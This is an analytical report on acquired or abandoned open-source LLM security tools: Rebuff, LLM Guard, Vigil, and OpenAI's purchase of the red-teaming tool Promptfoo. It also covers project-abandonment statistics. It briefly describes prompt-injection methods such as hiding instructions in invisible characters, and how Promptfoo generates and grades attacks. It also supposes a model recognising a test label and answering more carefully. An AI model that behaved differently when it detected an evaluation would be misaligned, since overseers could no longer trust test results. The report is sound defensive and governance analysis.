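Protect AI probably stopped maintaining Rebuff because it had acquired a better tool, LLM Guard. Rebuff's last release came in the same month that Protect AI bought Laiyer AI, LLM Guard's developer, and Cankurt writes that the company moved its work on prompt injection into LLM Guard. LLM Guard could already run on a user's own machines, which was still an open item on Rebuff's roadmap. Protect AI had little reason to maintain two free filters for the same attacks. Changes to Rebuff's code continued for another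 seven months, so the company doesn't seem to have dropped it as soon as it had LLM Guard.

The case that LLM Guard was obsolete is weaker. It had 1,665 stars in May 2025, the month of its last release, according to Ecosyste.ms, and about 3,200 by October 2026. The new stars suggest that people were still looking for such a tool. In early 2026, Protect AI's page also listed 16 proposed changes awaiting a decision, so outsiders were still trying to improve the tool.

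A company that sells an improved version of a free tool has a reason to keep the free version available, because it attracts users who may later pay. But every improvement to the free version gives those users less reason to pay, and the engineers who could make the improvement often work on the paid version too. The cheapest policy may be to leave the free tool online and hardly change it. LLM Guard's record from late 2024 seems to fit this pattern.

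The overlap grew after the second sale. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Deploy Bravely with Prisma AIRS*, the company's paid AI security product protects running applications against prompt injection, malicious code, toxic content and leaks of sensitive data. LLM Guard has free checks for all four.

However, ModelScan also had a paid counterpart, and Protect AI's page listed an update to ModelScan on 18 February 2026, seven months after the Palo Alto purchase. Overlap with a paid product therefore doesn't always lead a company to stop work on the free one. LLM Guard had also overlapped with a paid product since the day Protect AI bought it, so something else must explain why the company stopped work on it in 2026 and not in 2024. My best guess is that competition with the paid version slowed the work and the Palo Alto purchase removed whoever still wanted to do it, but no public record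 confirms this.

Swanda plainly stayed interested in defending language models. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence later in 2024, and he was the first author of a Cisco paper on the subject, *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025). According to Cisco, he has since worked on open-source security software there, including Project Quarry. He kept doing much the same kind of work, but for an employer with its own product. He had to work on Vigil in the evenings, and the job probably gave him less reason to do so.

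Less is known about the people who built the other two tools. Ecosyste.ms figures imply that LLM Guard's main contributor made about 80% of the 479 changes counted, and Rebuff's made about 53% of 314. LLM Guard therefore depended on one person even more than garak did. If Protect AI moved that person to the paid version, or if they left, work on the free version would have slowed even if nobody had decided that it should.

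None of this shows that Protect AI shortened the life of Rebuff or LLM Guard. Vigil, which no company took over, received its last recorded change five months after it began, while Rebuff lasted over fifteen months and LLM Guard more than two years. Protect AI may have kept both tools going longer than their authors would have, but both were young and active when it bought them, so there is little reason to call either purchase a rescue.

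### What LLM Guard's users were left with

Users can still install LLM Guard 0.3.16, and the MIT licence still lets them change and share it. In that sense Protect AI kept its promise that the core would stay open source, but the promise covered only the licence, which doesn't oblige anyone to fix bugs.

There is also a fork. PyPI's *LLM Guard Rails* describes a package called llm-guardrails-maintained, which a developer with the GitHub username Nikhilsinghbora publishes. The description compares its release schedule with the original's as if the original were still active, so the fork probably predates the archiving. Its maintainer lists several repairs:

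- updates to two packages that LLM Guard depends on, both of which had known security flaws;
- fixes for bugs in the checks for personal data, prompt injection and malicious links;
- support for Python 3.13 and 3.14, which the original doesn't have;
- a new check with more than ten patterns for attacks on software agents.

These are the maintainer's own claims, but they are specific enough to check against the code. They also show why a clean security listing can mislead. PyPI Stats' *llm-guard* lists no known vulnerabilities in version 0.3.16, but it apparently covers only flaws in LLM Guard's own code. A flaw in one of LLM Guard's dependencies can be just as dangerous.

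The fork's description doesn't mention retraining the prompt injection classifier, which is the part most likely to go out of date. Retraining takes recent examples of attacks, computing time and expertise. The fork also has a different package name, so the old install command still installs the version from May 2025. And it seems to depend on one person, which is how many of these tools got into trouble.

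Users could instead switch to another filter. Cankurt recommends NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and another open-source tool, Guardrails AI. Ben suggests first checking which parts of LLM Guard a team uses, since most teams run only about four of its checks: personal data, passwords and keys, prompt injection, and sometimes toxic language. Ben has an interest in making the move look easy, but the advice is sensible whichever product a team chooses. The new filter could also change owners. The security company Check Point took over Lakera Guard, a commercial alternative, in September 2025.

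### Why an archived filter is worse than an archived utility

A package that blocks prompt injection becomes less effective after it is archived, because attackers keep finding new methods. An archived package that converts dates between formats, by contrast, will do the same job next year if it still runs.

A hypothetical filter blocks 95% of attacks of the kinds its authors knew about and 40% of newer kinds. If newer kinds make up a tenth of all attacks, the filter blocks 89.5% of the total (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%). Once they make up half, it blocks 67.5%. The developer couldn't see this drop in a log of blocked messages, which doesn't include the attacks that got through. The developer might even see fewer alarms and conclude that attacks had become rarer.

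On 11 January 2024, eleven days after Vigil's last release, the researcher Riley Goodside publicised a way of hiding instructions in invisible characters. Swanda's roundup for Robust Intelligence described the trick and advised companies to detect or remove the characters. Vigil's list of checks doesn't include one for invisible text, although its classifier or database might catch some of these messages. LLM Guard has a check for invisible text.

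Attackers can also install LLM Guard on a laptop and try different wordings until one passes. This is true of any open-source filter, but active maintainers can update the filter when they learn of the new wording. If the project is archived, the wording keeps working against everyone who hasn't changed their own copy.

Rebuff and Vigil can both add attacks to their databases without help from their developers, but this helps only a little. Vigil adds messages that several of its checks have already caught, so its additions are mostly variations on attacks it could already recognise. Rebuff's canary word catches some attacks that its other checks missed, but only if the model reveals the word. If an attacker gets the model to delete a table without repeating its instructions, Rebuff does not add the attack to its database.

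Vigil's databases also depend on the models used to build them. Swanda published the lists of known attacks already converted into numbers, some with OpenAI's ada-002 model and others with models that run locally. The latest list on his Hugging Face page, *Adam Swanda*, dates from October 2023. Users can meaningfully compare new messages with a list only if they convert them with the same model. If OpenAI retires ada-002, anyone relying on the lists made with it will have to switch to a local version or convert the attacks again.

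Parts of a filter go out of date at different speeds. LLM Guard's checks for message length, forbidden phrases and correctly formatted data are utilities that should work for as long as the package runs. The check for passwords and keys goes out of date faster than these, though more slowly than the prompt injection check, because companies keep introducing new key formats, as Ben points out, and an old check won't recognise them. A team could reasonably keep the first group for a while and replace the checks for keys and prompt injection immediately.

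An old filter may still be better than none, since many attackers use old methods. But developers may rely on it more than they should. For instance, they might let a chatbot read customer records because they believe the filter blocks prompt injection. Utilities such as date converters can also have serious security flaws, but people rarely give other software more access because they have one installed.

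### Why an archive notice still helps

By the time owners archive a tool, they have usually stopped maintaining it, and users learn this from the archive notice. Archiving doesn't itself make the tool less safe. Ben, who has no commercial reason to favor LLM Guard's owner, calls archiving a repository more honest than abandoning it without notice.

Rebuff's users had no such notice for nine months after its last code change, and Vigil's users had none for at least fourteen. When Ecosyste.ms last checked Vigil's repository, in March 2025, it wasn't archived, and its README still listed a program for evaluating Vigil as "coming soon". A newcomer could easily have thought it was a young project still in development. Swanda did at least label it experimental and warn against relying on it alone.

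A notice also helps people who might continue the work. While a project looks maintained, a volunteer who wants to fix it will usually send the fix to the existing maintainers and wait, as happened with LLM Guard. Once the owner archives the repository, volunteers know they need to fork it, and users know to look for a fork. But nobody can post new issues in an archived repository, so users can't warn each other there about a flaw or recommend a fork. An owner can avoid most of that problem by linking to a good fork before archiving.

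Many users never see the notice because they don't visit GitHub. PyPI's *Rebuff.ai* page had no archive notice in December 2026, nineteen months after Protect AI archived the repository, even though PyPI has a marker for archived projects. LangChain's documentation still explained how to install Rebuff in 2026. Its example may not run, because it uses an older set of commands than the instructions for version 0.1.1. Langfuse, which makes monitoring software for language-model applications, still uses LLM Guard in the example in its *Security and Guardrails* guide. A developer who follows either guide could install an abandoned filter without seeing a warning.

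## Promptfoo's purchase by OpenAI and the neutrality of a testing tool

People use Promptfoo, a free testing program, to look for flaws in applications built on language models and to compare models from different companies. OpenAI has owned it since spring 2026. Because OpenAI makes some of those models, it has a more direct stake in Promptfoo's results than NVIDIA has in garak's.

### From a personal account to OpenAI

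Ian Webster, who led the language-model team at the chat service Discord, started Promptfoo. While at Discord, he noticed that traditional security scanners couldn't cope with AI products, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Ecosyste.ms dates the repository, originally in Webster's personal GitHub account, to 28 April 2023. The first version came out five days later.

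Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around the tool in 2024. They recall in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that they wanted to help developers test AI applications, and soon found that security and safety testing was the biggest obstacle for large companies. Investors led by Insight Partners put in $18.4 million in July 2025, according to AppSec Santa, and the staff grew to 23.

On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build the company's technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run AI agents. The deal had apparently closed by April, when Promptfoo's GitHub README described it as part of OpenAI.

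Promptfoo was thriving when OpenAI bought it, so the takeover wasn't a rescue. Ecosyste.ms' *promptfoo* shows 353,228 downloads in one month before the sale. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often install a fresh copy for every run, but Webster and D'Angelo counted 130,000 developers using the tool each month. (They put the total at 350,000 developers and more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. The Next Web gives much lower figures, 125,000 developers and just over 30 of those companies.) Promptfoo was also unlikely to be short of money, having raised its $18.4 million only eight months before the sale. The case therefore helps show how much neutrality a tool loses in a takeover, but it offers almost no evidence about whether takeovers save tools.

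### The promises so far

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised that it would stay open source and keep supporting many companies' models. In its announcement, OpenAI committed to continuing the open-source project but didn't mention other companies' models. The promise to keep supporting those models therefore comes only from the founders, who now work for OpenAI.

Neither announcement named a licence. After the sale, Promptfoo wrote in its README that the tool "remains open source and MIT licensed", and Ecosyste.ms still listed the MIT licence in June 2026. Promptfoo has kept that promise, but it was easy to keep, since a permissive licence doesn't stop OpenAI from building closed products on the code.

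Releases also continued. Snyk's *promptfoo vulnerabilities* lists versions on 9, 12 and 24 March, and Ecosyste.ms' count implies nine more by 28 May, or about one a week. From 2023 until the sale, a new version came out every two or three days on average, but that includes bursts such as three versions within nine hours in August 2024. Weekly releases are still frequent for a program of this age.

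The tool also still works with OpenAI's rivals. Promptfoo's *LLM Providers* lists models from Anthropic, Google, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Meta and Moonshot, as well as models run on the user's own computer. Some of these, such as Claude Opus 5.5, came out after the sale, so the list has been updated since then. OpenAI has eight entries to Anthropic's two, but it sells many separate products, and Promptfoo's *Release Notes* show that at least two of the eight were there in 2025, when Promptfoo was still independent.

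Nine months is too short a time to judge how the purchase will affect Promptfoo. Work on LLM Guard slowed within a year of its purchase by Protect AI, which had an overlapping paid product. OpenAI will have one too, since it plans to build Promptfoo's kind of testing into Frontier.

In a guide dated 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down its own testing product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo instead, which suggests that it wants to keep the free tool going. Customers had used Evals through OpenAI's website, which stored their tests and results. With Promptfoo, they keep the tests in a file alongside their own code and can run them on their own machines. It would now be awkward for OpenAI to neglect Promptfoo, because it has sent its own customers there.

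Those customers have to rebuild their tests by hand. OpenAI warns them that scores may not match between the two systems. It also tells them to check any rebuilt grader before relying on it, especially one that uses a language model as the judge. The same warning applies to changes that OpenAI might make within Promptfoo.

### Why ownership weakens a test result

TinyFish, a critic of the sale, argues that developers used Promptfoo because it belonged to nobody, and that "neutrality was the product". Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

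1. A test result persuades outsiders only if the tester would have reported a bad result had there been one.
2. A model developer gains when its own models do well and its rivals' models do badly.
3. So when a model developer owns the testing tool, a good result for one of its models is weaker evidence than the same result from an independent tool.

To use invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An independent tester gives a clean report to 90% of safe chatbots and 20% of unsafe ones. After a clean report, the outsider should think the chatbot is about 82% likely to be safe (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2)).

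If the tester's owner quietly turns half of the bad reports into clean ones, 95% of safe chatbots and 60% of unsafe ones get a clean report. The chance that a chatbot with a clean report is safe then falls to 61%. If the owner turned every bad report into a clean one, the chance would fall to 50%, the same as with no report.

But an outsider who sees only a one-in-ten chance that the owner is doing this to half of all reports should still be about 79% confident. Ownership by a model developer weakens the evidence by an amount that depends on how likely interference is and how easily anyone could get away with it.

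Developers gain from good results on their own models, but OpenAI also loses if a customer's agent leaks private data, and a security tool that misses attacks is hard to sell. If someone caught OpenAI rigging Promptfoo, the scandal would probably hurt the company more than a few flattering scores would help it. These are good reasons to doubt that OpenAI would do anything blatant, but weaker reasons to doubt that it would make small choices that favor its models and that people could defend individually.

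Before OpenAI bought it, Promptfoo belonged to a start-up that sold security testing and could gain from alarming results, so TinyFish is wrong to say it belonged to nobody. But that incentive applied about equally to everyone's models, whereas OpenAI has a reason to prefer good results for its own.

A developer who runs Promptfoo to find and fix bugs isn't trying to persuade anyone, and a tool that finds real bugs is useful whoever owns it. Neutrality matters much more when a company is choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic, or showing test results to an auditor. OpenAI promises Frontier customers reports that help them document their testing and meet "governance, risk, and compliance expectations", so an auditor could soon be reading a report from OpenAI's tool about an agent that runs on OpenAI's model and platform.

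### Three replies, and where they fall short

Anyone can inspect Promptfoo's code, users run the tests themselves, and anyone unhappy with the project can fork it. Defenders of the sale can point to these facts, which make Promptfoo much easier to trust than a closed tool with the same owner. The strength of this defense depends on which parts of a test are in the code.

In a red-team scan, Promptfoo attacks an application much as garak attacks a model. The user first describes the application and what it should refuse to do. Each "plugin" then generates attacks, five by default, for one kind of risk, such as leaks of personal data. "Strategies" disguise the attacks or spread them over several turns of conversation. A language model called the grader marks each of the application's answers as a pass or a fail, and Promptfoo reports the failures by severity.

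The user's own machine runs the program and contacts the application, but much of the important work happens elsewhere. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* is inconsistent about what writes the attacks by default, naming a model the user pays for through an OpenAI account in one place and Promptfoo's own remote service in another. For users without an OpenAI account, Promptfoo's servers handle both the attacks and the grading. In every case, the user now depends on OpenAI. Users can't learn from the public code what the remote service does or whether it has changed since last week.

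Users can switch the remote service off and run everything locally, but Promptfoo warns that locally written attacks are usually worse. A fork would therefore need its own attack service to match the original, even though it would start with all the public code. TinyFish adds that a fork can't take along the project's 248 contributors or its large corporate users. Users of some older security tools built successful forks after the owners changed the licence, but OpenAI has not changed Promptfoo's.

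Inspecting Promptfoo's code is also a poor way to find attacks that the tool leaves out. Promptfoo had 157 plugins before the sale, according to its *Red Team Plugins*. If the maintainers deleted one, somebody would probably notice. But if OpenAI's researchers found a new way to make OpenAI's models misbehave and nobody wrote a plugin for it, there would be no deleted code to find. Delaying the plugin might even be responsible, since publishing an attack before the models can resist it helps attackers.

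OpenAI could also raise its models' scores on Promptfoo's tests without changing the tests. Webster and D'Angelo plan to build their technology into "the model and infrastructure layers" at OpenAI. If that means training models to resist the attacks Promptfoo generates, the models may become safer, but their scores would probably improve more than their safety. Rivals can also train on the public attacks, but they can't see how the remote service generates new ones.

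Promptfoo's *OpenAI* explains that the tool's built-in requests to OpenAI's models also include a label identifying Promptfoo as the sender. OpenAI's servers could therefore recognise a test and have the model answer more carefully, though there is no evidence that they do. The label has innocent uses, such as counting traffic, and users can change it. But people can't tell from Promptfoo's code how OpenAI uses the label, because that happens on OpenAI's side.

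The ranking of results also leaves some room for bias. Each plugin has a default severity, from low to critical, which affects the order of problems in the report and the statistics on the dashboard. Anyone can inspect these defaults in the public code, but the code doesn't show the order in which maintainers deal with complaints.

Suppose Promptfoo wrongly fails harmless answers from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. An OpenAI engineer can message a colleague on the Promptfoo team, while an Anthropic engineer has to open an issue and wait behind the others, of which there were 318 in June 2026. If the team fixes the mistakes that hurt OpenAI's models sooner, OpenAI's scores improve relative to Anthropic's, even though every fix was correct and nobody intended any harm. I think this is the most likely way for Promptfoo to become biased, and it would be very hard to detect from the code.

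### Is the default grader an OpenAI model?

TinyFish claims that the default grader for red-team scans runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. Two pages of Promptfoo's documentation, *About the Grader* and *Preventing False Positives*, give gpt-5 as the default.

Promptfoo also has ordinary tests, in which the user writes the criteria, for instance that an answer should be polite. For these, the default depends on which company's access key the user has. Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric* has this list:

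- gpt-5 for an OpenAI key
- claude-sonnet-5 for an Anthropic key
- gemini-2.5-pro for a Google key
- mistral-large-latest for a Mistral key

Someone comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's will normally have API keys for both. Promptfoo's list starts with OpenAI but doesn't give the full order of priority, so it's safer to choose a grader than to guess which one Promptfoo will use.

The documentation is also inconsistent about which OpenAI model does the grading. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* names GPT-6 Sol as the built-in OpenAI grader, as does the page on OpenAI's models, which is recent enough to cover GPT-6.2, from mid-November 2026. Most likely the default changed for at least some kinds of test and nobody updated the other pages. Two people who ran the same tests on the default settings six months apart may therefore have had different graders without knowing it.

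Promptfoo already used OpenAI's models for grading by default before OpenAI bought it. The default appears in an old copy of the documentation, hosted by DagsHub, that lists Claude 1 among Anthropic's models. Webster, then an independent developer, presumably chose OpenAI's models because most of his users had an OpenAI account. The default therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI has biased the tool, but OpenAI now owns the tool and earns money from the grading, even when the model under test is a rival's.

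Promptfoo also advises users to keep using OpenAI to write attacks, because companies such as Anthropic may close the accounts of people who generate harmful prompts. The advice may well be good, but it is harder to trust when it comes from a subsidiary of OpenAI.

Users can replace the grader with a single command-line option. However, if a user names the model under test in the configuration file's defaultTest.provider setting, that model will also grade its own answers in a red-team scan, even if the user has named a separate grader in the usual place. Promptfoo documents this and explains how to avoid it, but a user who hasn't read that note could publish results without realizing that the model graded itself.

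### The same attacks with a more lenient grader

The choice of grader can greatly change the results even if every attack stays the same. In an invented example, a company is choosing between two models for a staff chatbot that must not reveal information about other employees. It sends each model the same 200 attacks and saves the answers. Some answers are clear violations, such as stating a colleague's salary. Others are borderline, as when the chatbot refuses to state the salary but mentions that it is above the team's average.

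A strict grader fails both kinds of answer, and a lenient one fails only the clear violations.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear violations | 10 | 25 |
| Borderline answers | 30 | 5 |
| Clean answers | 160 | 170 |
| Failure rate with the strict grader | 20% | 15% |
| Failure rate with the lenient grader | 5% | 12.5% |

Model B looks safer with the strict grader. Switching to the lenient one, with the same attacks and answers, cuts Model A's failure rate by three quarters and makes it look much safer than Model B.

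The lenient grader also applies the same rule to both models, so a check for favouritism towards a particular company would find none. It helps Model A only because most of Model A's mistakes are borderline. If Model A's developer owned the tool, it could adopt the lenient grader for respectable reasons, since people disagree about borderline answers, and still benefit.

Promptfoo's grading rules changed while the company was still independent. The notes for version 0.103.12, from January 2025, list a fix by Webster under which an empty response no longer counts as a failure in a red-team scan. This makes sense, because a chatbot that returns nothing hasn't leaked anything. But any application that returns nothing when attacked, perhaps because a filter blocks the reply, would have scored better after the update without becoming any safer. Ordinary maintenance can therefore shift scores too.

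Users can shift the scores themselves, sometimes by accident. In ordinary tests, the grader can give each answer a score from 0 to 1 as well as a verdict. If it returns only a score and the user hasn't set a minimum, any answer scoring above zero passes, even one with a score of 0.1.

### A conflict of interest without demonstrated bias

OpenAI has had a conflict of interest since the deal closed, however well its staff behave. But there is no public evidence that Promptfoo's results are biased towards OpenAI's models. TinyFish's complaint is about incentives and the lack of any announced barrier between the free project and OpenAI's commercial product.

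An outsider could look for bias by comparing versions of Promptfoo from before and after the sale, as with garak, but the remote service makes this harder because an old copy may still request its attacks from today's servers. The comparison therefore needs a saved set of attacks. Promptfoo writes its attacks to a file before running them, so someone who kept a file from early 2026 could run those attacks and a newly generated set against the current models of several companies. If OpenAI's models did much better than the others on the new attacks but not on the old ones, that would be a reason to examine how Promptfoo writes attacks.

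Even that wouldn't prove bias, because the new attacks might be of a kind that OpenAI's models had always handled well. A rise in OpenAI's scores would by itself be even weaker evidence, since the models might have become safer.

The grader is easier to check because the answers can stay fixed. Since July 2025, Promptfoo's paid version has been able to regrade the answers from an old scan under new rules without repeating the attacks. If OpenAI changes the default grader, customers with this feature can measure how much the change affects each model's score.

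### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard against a biased grader is a published comparison of its marks with people's. People from outside OpenAI would mark several hundred saved answers by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one. Graders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and perhaps one that runs locally, would then mark the same answers. The comparison should report how often each grader disagrees with the people, broken down by the company whose model gave the answer. If OpenAI's grader wrongly passed 8% of the bad answers from OpenAI's models and 3% of those from other companies' models, users would know to pick another grader. The comparison would cost OpenAI very little, but OpenAI would have to repeat it whenever the default grader changed. No such comparison seems to exist yet.

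Outside maintainers would help with choices that aren't visible in the code. If people from Anthropic and a university, for example, could approve changes to the plugins and grading rules, the maintainers' colleagues at OpenAI would no longer be the only people with direct access to them. Shortly after the sale, Socket's *promptfoo* listed five accounts with publishing rights on npm, the package index that Promptfoo uses, but it's unclear who employs their owners. Ecosyste.ms found no governance file in the repository in June 2026, so there may be no written rule for how an outsider becomes a maintainer. Rivals might also hesitate to lend engineers to a tool that OpenAI owns, though Anthropic at least had a reason to care about it, since the project's description still listed both companies among its users that month.

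Foundation ownership would protect Promptfoo's neutrality most. A foundation that held the repository, the package name and the trademark could refuse a change that favoured OpenAI, or appoint new maintainers if OpenAI lost interest. But this would have little effect unless the foundation also controlled the remote service that generates the attacks, which is expensive to run and which OpenAI probably wants for Frontier. Neither of the March announcements mentions a foundation.

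Users can already choose a grader from a company whose models they aren't testing, and fix its exact version where the company offers dated ones. They can also save the attack file and report the grader and the Promptfoo version with their results. A rival that doubts the scores can then rerun the same attacks with a different grader.

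## How often projects are abandoned and who takes them over

The takeovers of garak, Rebuff, LLM Guard and Promptfoo are well documented, but four cases can't show how often companies take over small safety tools, or how many such tools are abandoned without any company taking an interest. No published study seems to have counted either. Researchers have counted abandoned projects in open-source software generally, and more recently among some kinds of AI testing tool, but mostly didn't record changes of owner. A short public list of tools allows a rough count of takeovers.

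### Two counts of lost core teams

Avelino and colleagues started with the 500 most-starred GitHub projects in each of six programming languages. They dropped projects with incomplete records or less than two years of history, and a few that weren't software or whose owners had declared them unmaintained. Of the 1,932 that remained, 315 (16%) had at some point lost all their core developers. New core developers later took over 128 of those 315 (41%).

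Of the 1,932 projects, 57% depended on a single developer. The successor was usually one person too, and 64% of the surviving projects found a successor within a year. In 52% of them, all the new core developers had contributed before the old team left, so existing contributors are good candidates to take over a project.

*Myth* repeated the exercise in 2024 with 36,464 projects, each of which needed only 20 stars, ten contributors and two years of history. Of these, 32,689 (about 90%) had lost their whole core team at least once, and 8,849 of those (27%) attracted a new core developer. The first loss came within three years in 70% of cases.

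### Why one study finds 41% and the other 27%

Popularity probably explains part of the gap. Avelino and colleagues surveyed the new core developers, and 53% of those who gave a reason said they had stepped in because they were using the project themselves. A project among the 500 most-starred in its language has many more users who might take it over than a project with 20 stars.

The studies also seem to measure absence up to different dates. Avelino and colleagues count a developer as absent if their last change came at least a year before the project's most recent one. If a lone developer stops work in March 2016 and nobody touches the code again, the developer's last change is also the project's, so the project never counts as abandoned. It would count as abandoned if someone else corrected a typo in April 2017, more than a year later.

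*Myth* appears to count a developer as gone after a year without changes, whether or not anyone else is still working on the project. That definition would include every project that went silent, and none of these has a new core developer. If a third of the abandoned projects in *Myth* were silent and the rest survived at the rate in the earlier study, the overall survival rate would be 27% (2/3 × 41%). The real share of silent projects is unknown, but the definition alone could produce the whole gap between the two studies' survival rates. It would also help explain why one study found that 16% of projects had lost their core team and the other found almost 90%.

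Another difference, however, may make 27% a little too high. Avelino and colleagues count a project as surviving only if it recovered from the latest loss of its core team, while *Myth* seems to count recovery from any loss. About 7,000 of the projects in *Myth* lost their core team more than once.

Both rates also depend on how long a project must be inactive to count as abandoned, and on when the researchers stop tracking it. *Beyond the Grave* (Malviya Thakur, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) tested different cutoffs on 18,030 scientific projects. All of them counted as abandoned with a one-month cutoff, compared with 8,010 with a 36-month cutoff.

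They then had students classify 750 projects that had gone quiet and come back. Only about 28% had recovered for good, while 32% had recovered and declined again. In another 11.5%, the apparent revival was just automated changes or a single burst of work. The sample favoured well-known projects, so these shares may not hold for obscure ones. But the results suggest that some of the 128 survivors from 2019 have probably lapsed since.

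### Where companies appear in these studies

Both studies track a project's developers rather than its owners, so neither the 41% nor the 27% is a rate of corporate takeover. The new core developer could be a volunteer, or an employee whose company does not control the repository.

A company can also take over a project without its developers leaving it. Derczynski kept working on garak when he joined NVIDIA, so his move wouldn't count as an abandonment or a survival in either study. The same is true of Promptfoo, whose founders went to OpenAI with it.

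The survey by Avelino and colleagues gives a rough idea of employers' involvement. They wrote to 144 new core developers and got 33 replies. Of the 32 who explained why they had taken on the project, four (13%) were paid to contribute. Employers' influence was probably wider than that, since others had used the project at work and maintained it partly for their jobs. One respondent had never thought the project was in danger, because a for-profit company was behind it.

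Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 5% of abandoned popular projects are continued by someone paid to work on them (41% × 13%). Because there were so few replies, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 12%, even if the people who replied were typical. The rate of takeover among these projects may well be lower, since paying a developer doesn't by itself give the employer control of the repository.

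Coelho and Valente found that acquisition was a rare cause of project failure. Two of the 154 explanations they collected were that a company had acquired the project and made a private version, and only one of those two projects met their definition of failure.

The study sampled only failed projects, so it left out any that a company bought and kept going. It therefore can't show how many acquisitions there were or what share ended badly. Within the sample, companies ended more projects by competing with them than by buying them. Of the 27 projects that lost out to a stronger competitor, seven lost to Google and five to Apple.

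The evidence on handing a project over is mixed. Besides two handovers that achieved little, Coelho and Valente found five failed projects whose owners didn't answer or didn't accept volunteers' offers of help. But they were studying failed projects, so they were bound to find failed handovers. They also looked at 348 projects that had come close to failing, with at most five changes in a year. Thirty-five recovered the next year, 14 of them with new core developers and two after a transfer to new maintainers.

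Forks of the failed projects rarely attracted much interest. One of the two big exceptions was Google's fork of a tool for building Android apps, which had 6,178 stars. Google maintained its own copy of the code without taking over the original repository, so this wouldn't count as a takeover, even though the result for users was much the same.

None of these figures describes AI safety tools. *Myth* took its projects from an index published in January 2020, more than three years before garak existed. Avelino and colleagues would have excluded Rebuff and Vigil even if the two had existed at the time, because work on each lasted less than two years.

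### What happens to AI testing tools

*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study so far. Robustness tools test whether a model still works when somebody tampers with its input or when conditions change. The researchers found 28 such tools on GitHub and checked them on 21 January 2026, counting a tool as active if its main code had changed in the previous 180 days.

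Combining their list of active tools with the origins they recorded gives this breakdown:

| Origin | Tools | Active | Inactive | Archived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 20 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Industry | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Individual | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 28 | 5 | 22 | 1 |

(The percentages in the paper's text imply 22 academic tools and five from industry, but the tool-by-tool listing has 20 and seven.)

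Two of the seven industry tools (29%) were active, compared with 15% of the academic ones. The difference is too small to mean much, because with one fewer active tool the industry rate would have been 14%. Still, five of the seven industry tools were inactive or archived, so a corporate origin does not guarantee upkeep.

The cutoff is also strict. Six of the 22 inactive tools were last changed in 2025, so a one-year cutoff could raise the number of active tools from five to as many as 11. Owotogbe and colleagues caution that an inactive tool may still be usable.

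They estimate that half of such tools go inactive within about 41 months of their first change. This includes the 180-day waiting period, so work typically stops after a little under three years. Rebuff, LLM Guard and Vigil all had short lives by that standard, and even under Protect AI's ownership, neither of its filters reached the typical age for a robustness tool. At 43 months, garak has already lasted longer than most.

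The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the busiest of the five active tools, moved in the opposite direction from garak when IBM contributed it to the Linux Foundation's LF AI & Data in 2020. It has remained active since, with far more contributors than the other four. This is only one example, and the toolbox was already a large project backed by a large company, so its continued activity can't all be credited to the foundation.

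Fairness tools, which check models for bias, seem to do somewhat better. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) examined 61 of them, of which 43% came from industry, 40% from universities and 17% from individuals. About 32% were active, 63% inactive and 5% archived. Projects from industry and other non-academic organisations were the most stable.

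The two studies measured activity differently, so comparing them doesn't show that fairness tools last longer because more of them come from companies. Mim and colleagues used a machine-learning classifier that considers factors such as the number of contributors and resolved issues, as well as the date of the last change. Companies may also choose to build the kinds of tool that more people want. And a tool that a company built isn't a good guide to one it bought, because the people who wanted the tool built are more likely to still be around to defend its budget.

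The broadest survey is *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), which covers 390 tools for auditing AI systems, including checklists and databases as well as software, and records what kind of organisation built each one. For-profit companies built 75% of the tools that give auditors controlled access to a company's models or data, but only 19% of those that help auditors collect data for themselves. Among tools for analysing a model's performance, the most popular came disproportionately from companies with more than 10,000 employees. Large companies therefore already have a great deal of influence over AI testing through tools they built themselves, apart from any projects they take over.

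None of the three studies tracks changes of owner. Ojewale and colleagues list the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox as the Linux Foundation's, while Owotogbe and colleagues class it as an industry tool. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the first refers to the tool's current owner and the second to its origin. A study of takeovers would need to record the origin and current owner of every tool.

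### Takeovers on a public list

Ecosyste.ms reproduces *Awesome LLM Security*, a list of security tools for large language models that its editors last changed on 28 March 2025. The 11 entries under "Tools" allow a small count of abandonments and takeovers. The table gives each tool's origin, any known takeover and its state in December 2026, where there is evidence for it.

| Tool | Origin | Taken over by | State |
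|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Academic | NVIDIA | Active |
| jailbreak-evaluation | Academic | None known | Unverified |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | Academic | None known | Unverified |
| Rebuff | Two developers | Protect AI | Archived |
| Vigil | Solo | None known | No recorded change since January 2024 |
| LLMFuzzer | Solo | None known | Unverified |
| Plexiglass | Unclear | None known | Unverified |
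| LLM Guard | Start-up | Protect AI | Archived |
| Prompt Fuzzer | Company | Not counted | Unverified |
| WhistleBlower | Company | Not counted | Unverified |
| PurpleLlama | Company (Meta) | Not counted | Unverified |

Labeling a project's origin involves some judgement. The list links jailbreak-evaluation and Open-Prompt-Injection to research papers, so they count as academic. LLMFuzzer is in a personal account, so it counts as solo.

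The strictest rule excludes the last four tools because companies published them from the start. One of these is LLM Guard, which began at Laiyer AI. Of the remaining seven, companies took over two, garak and Rebuff (29%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 71%).

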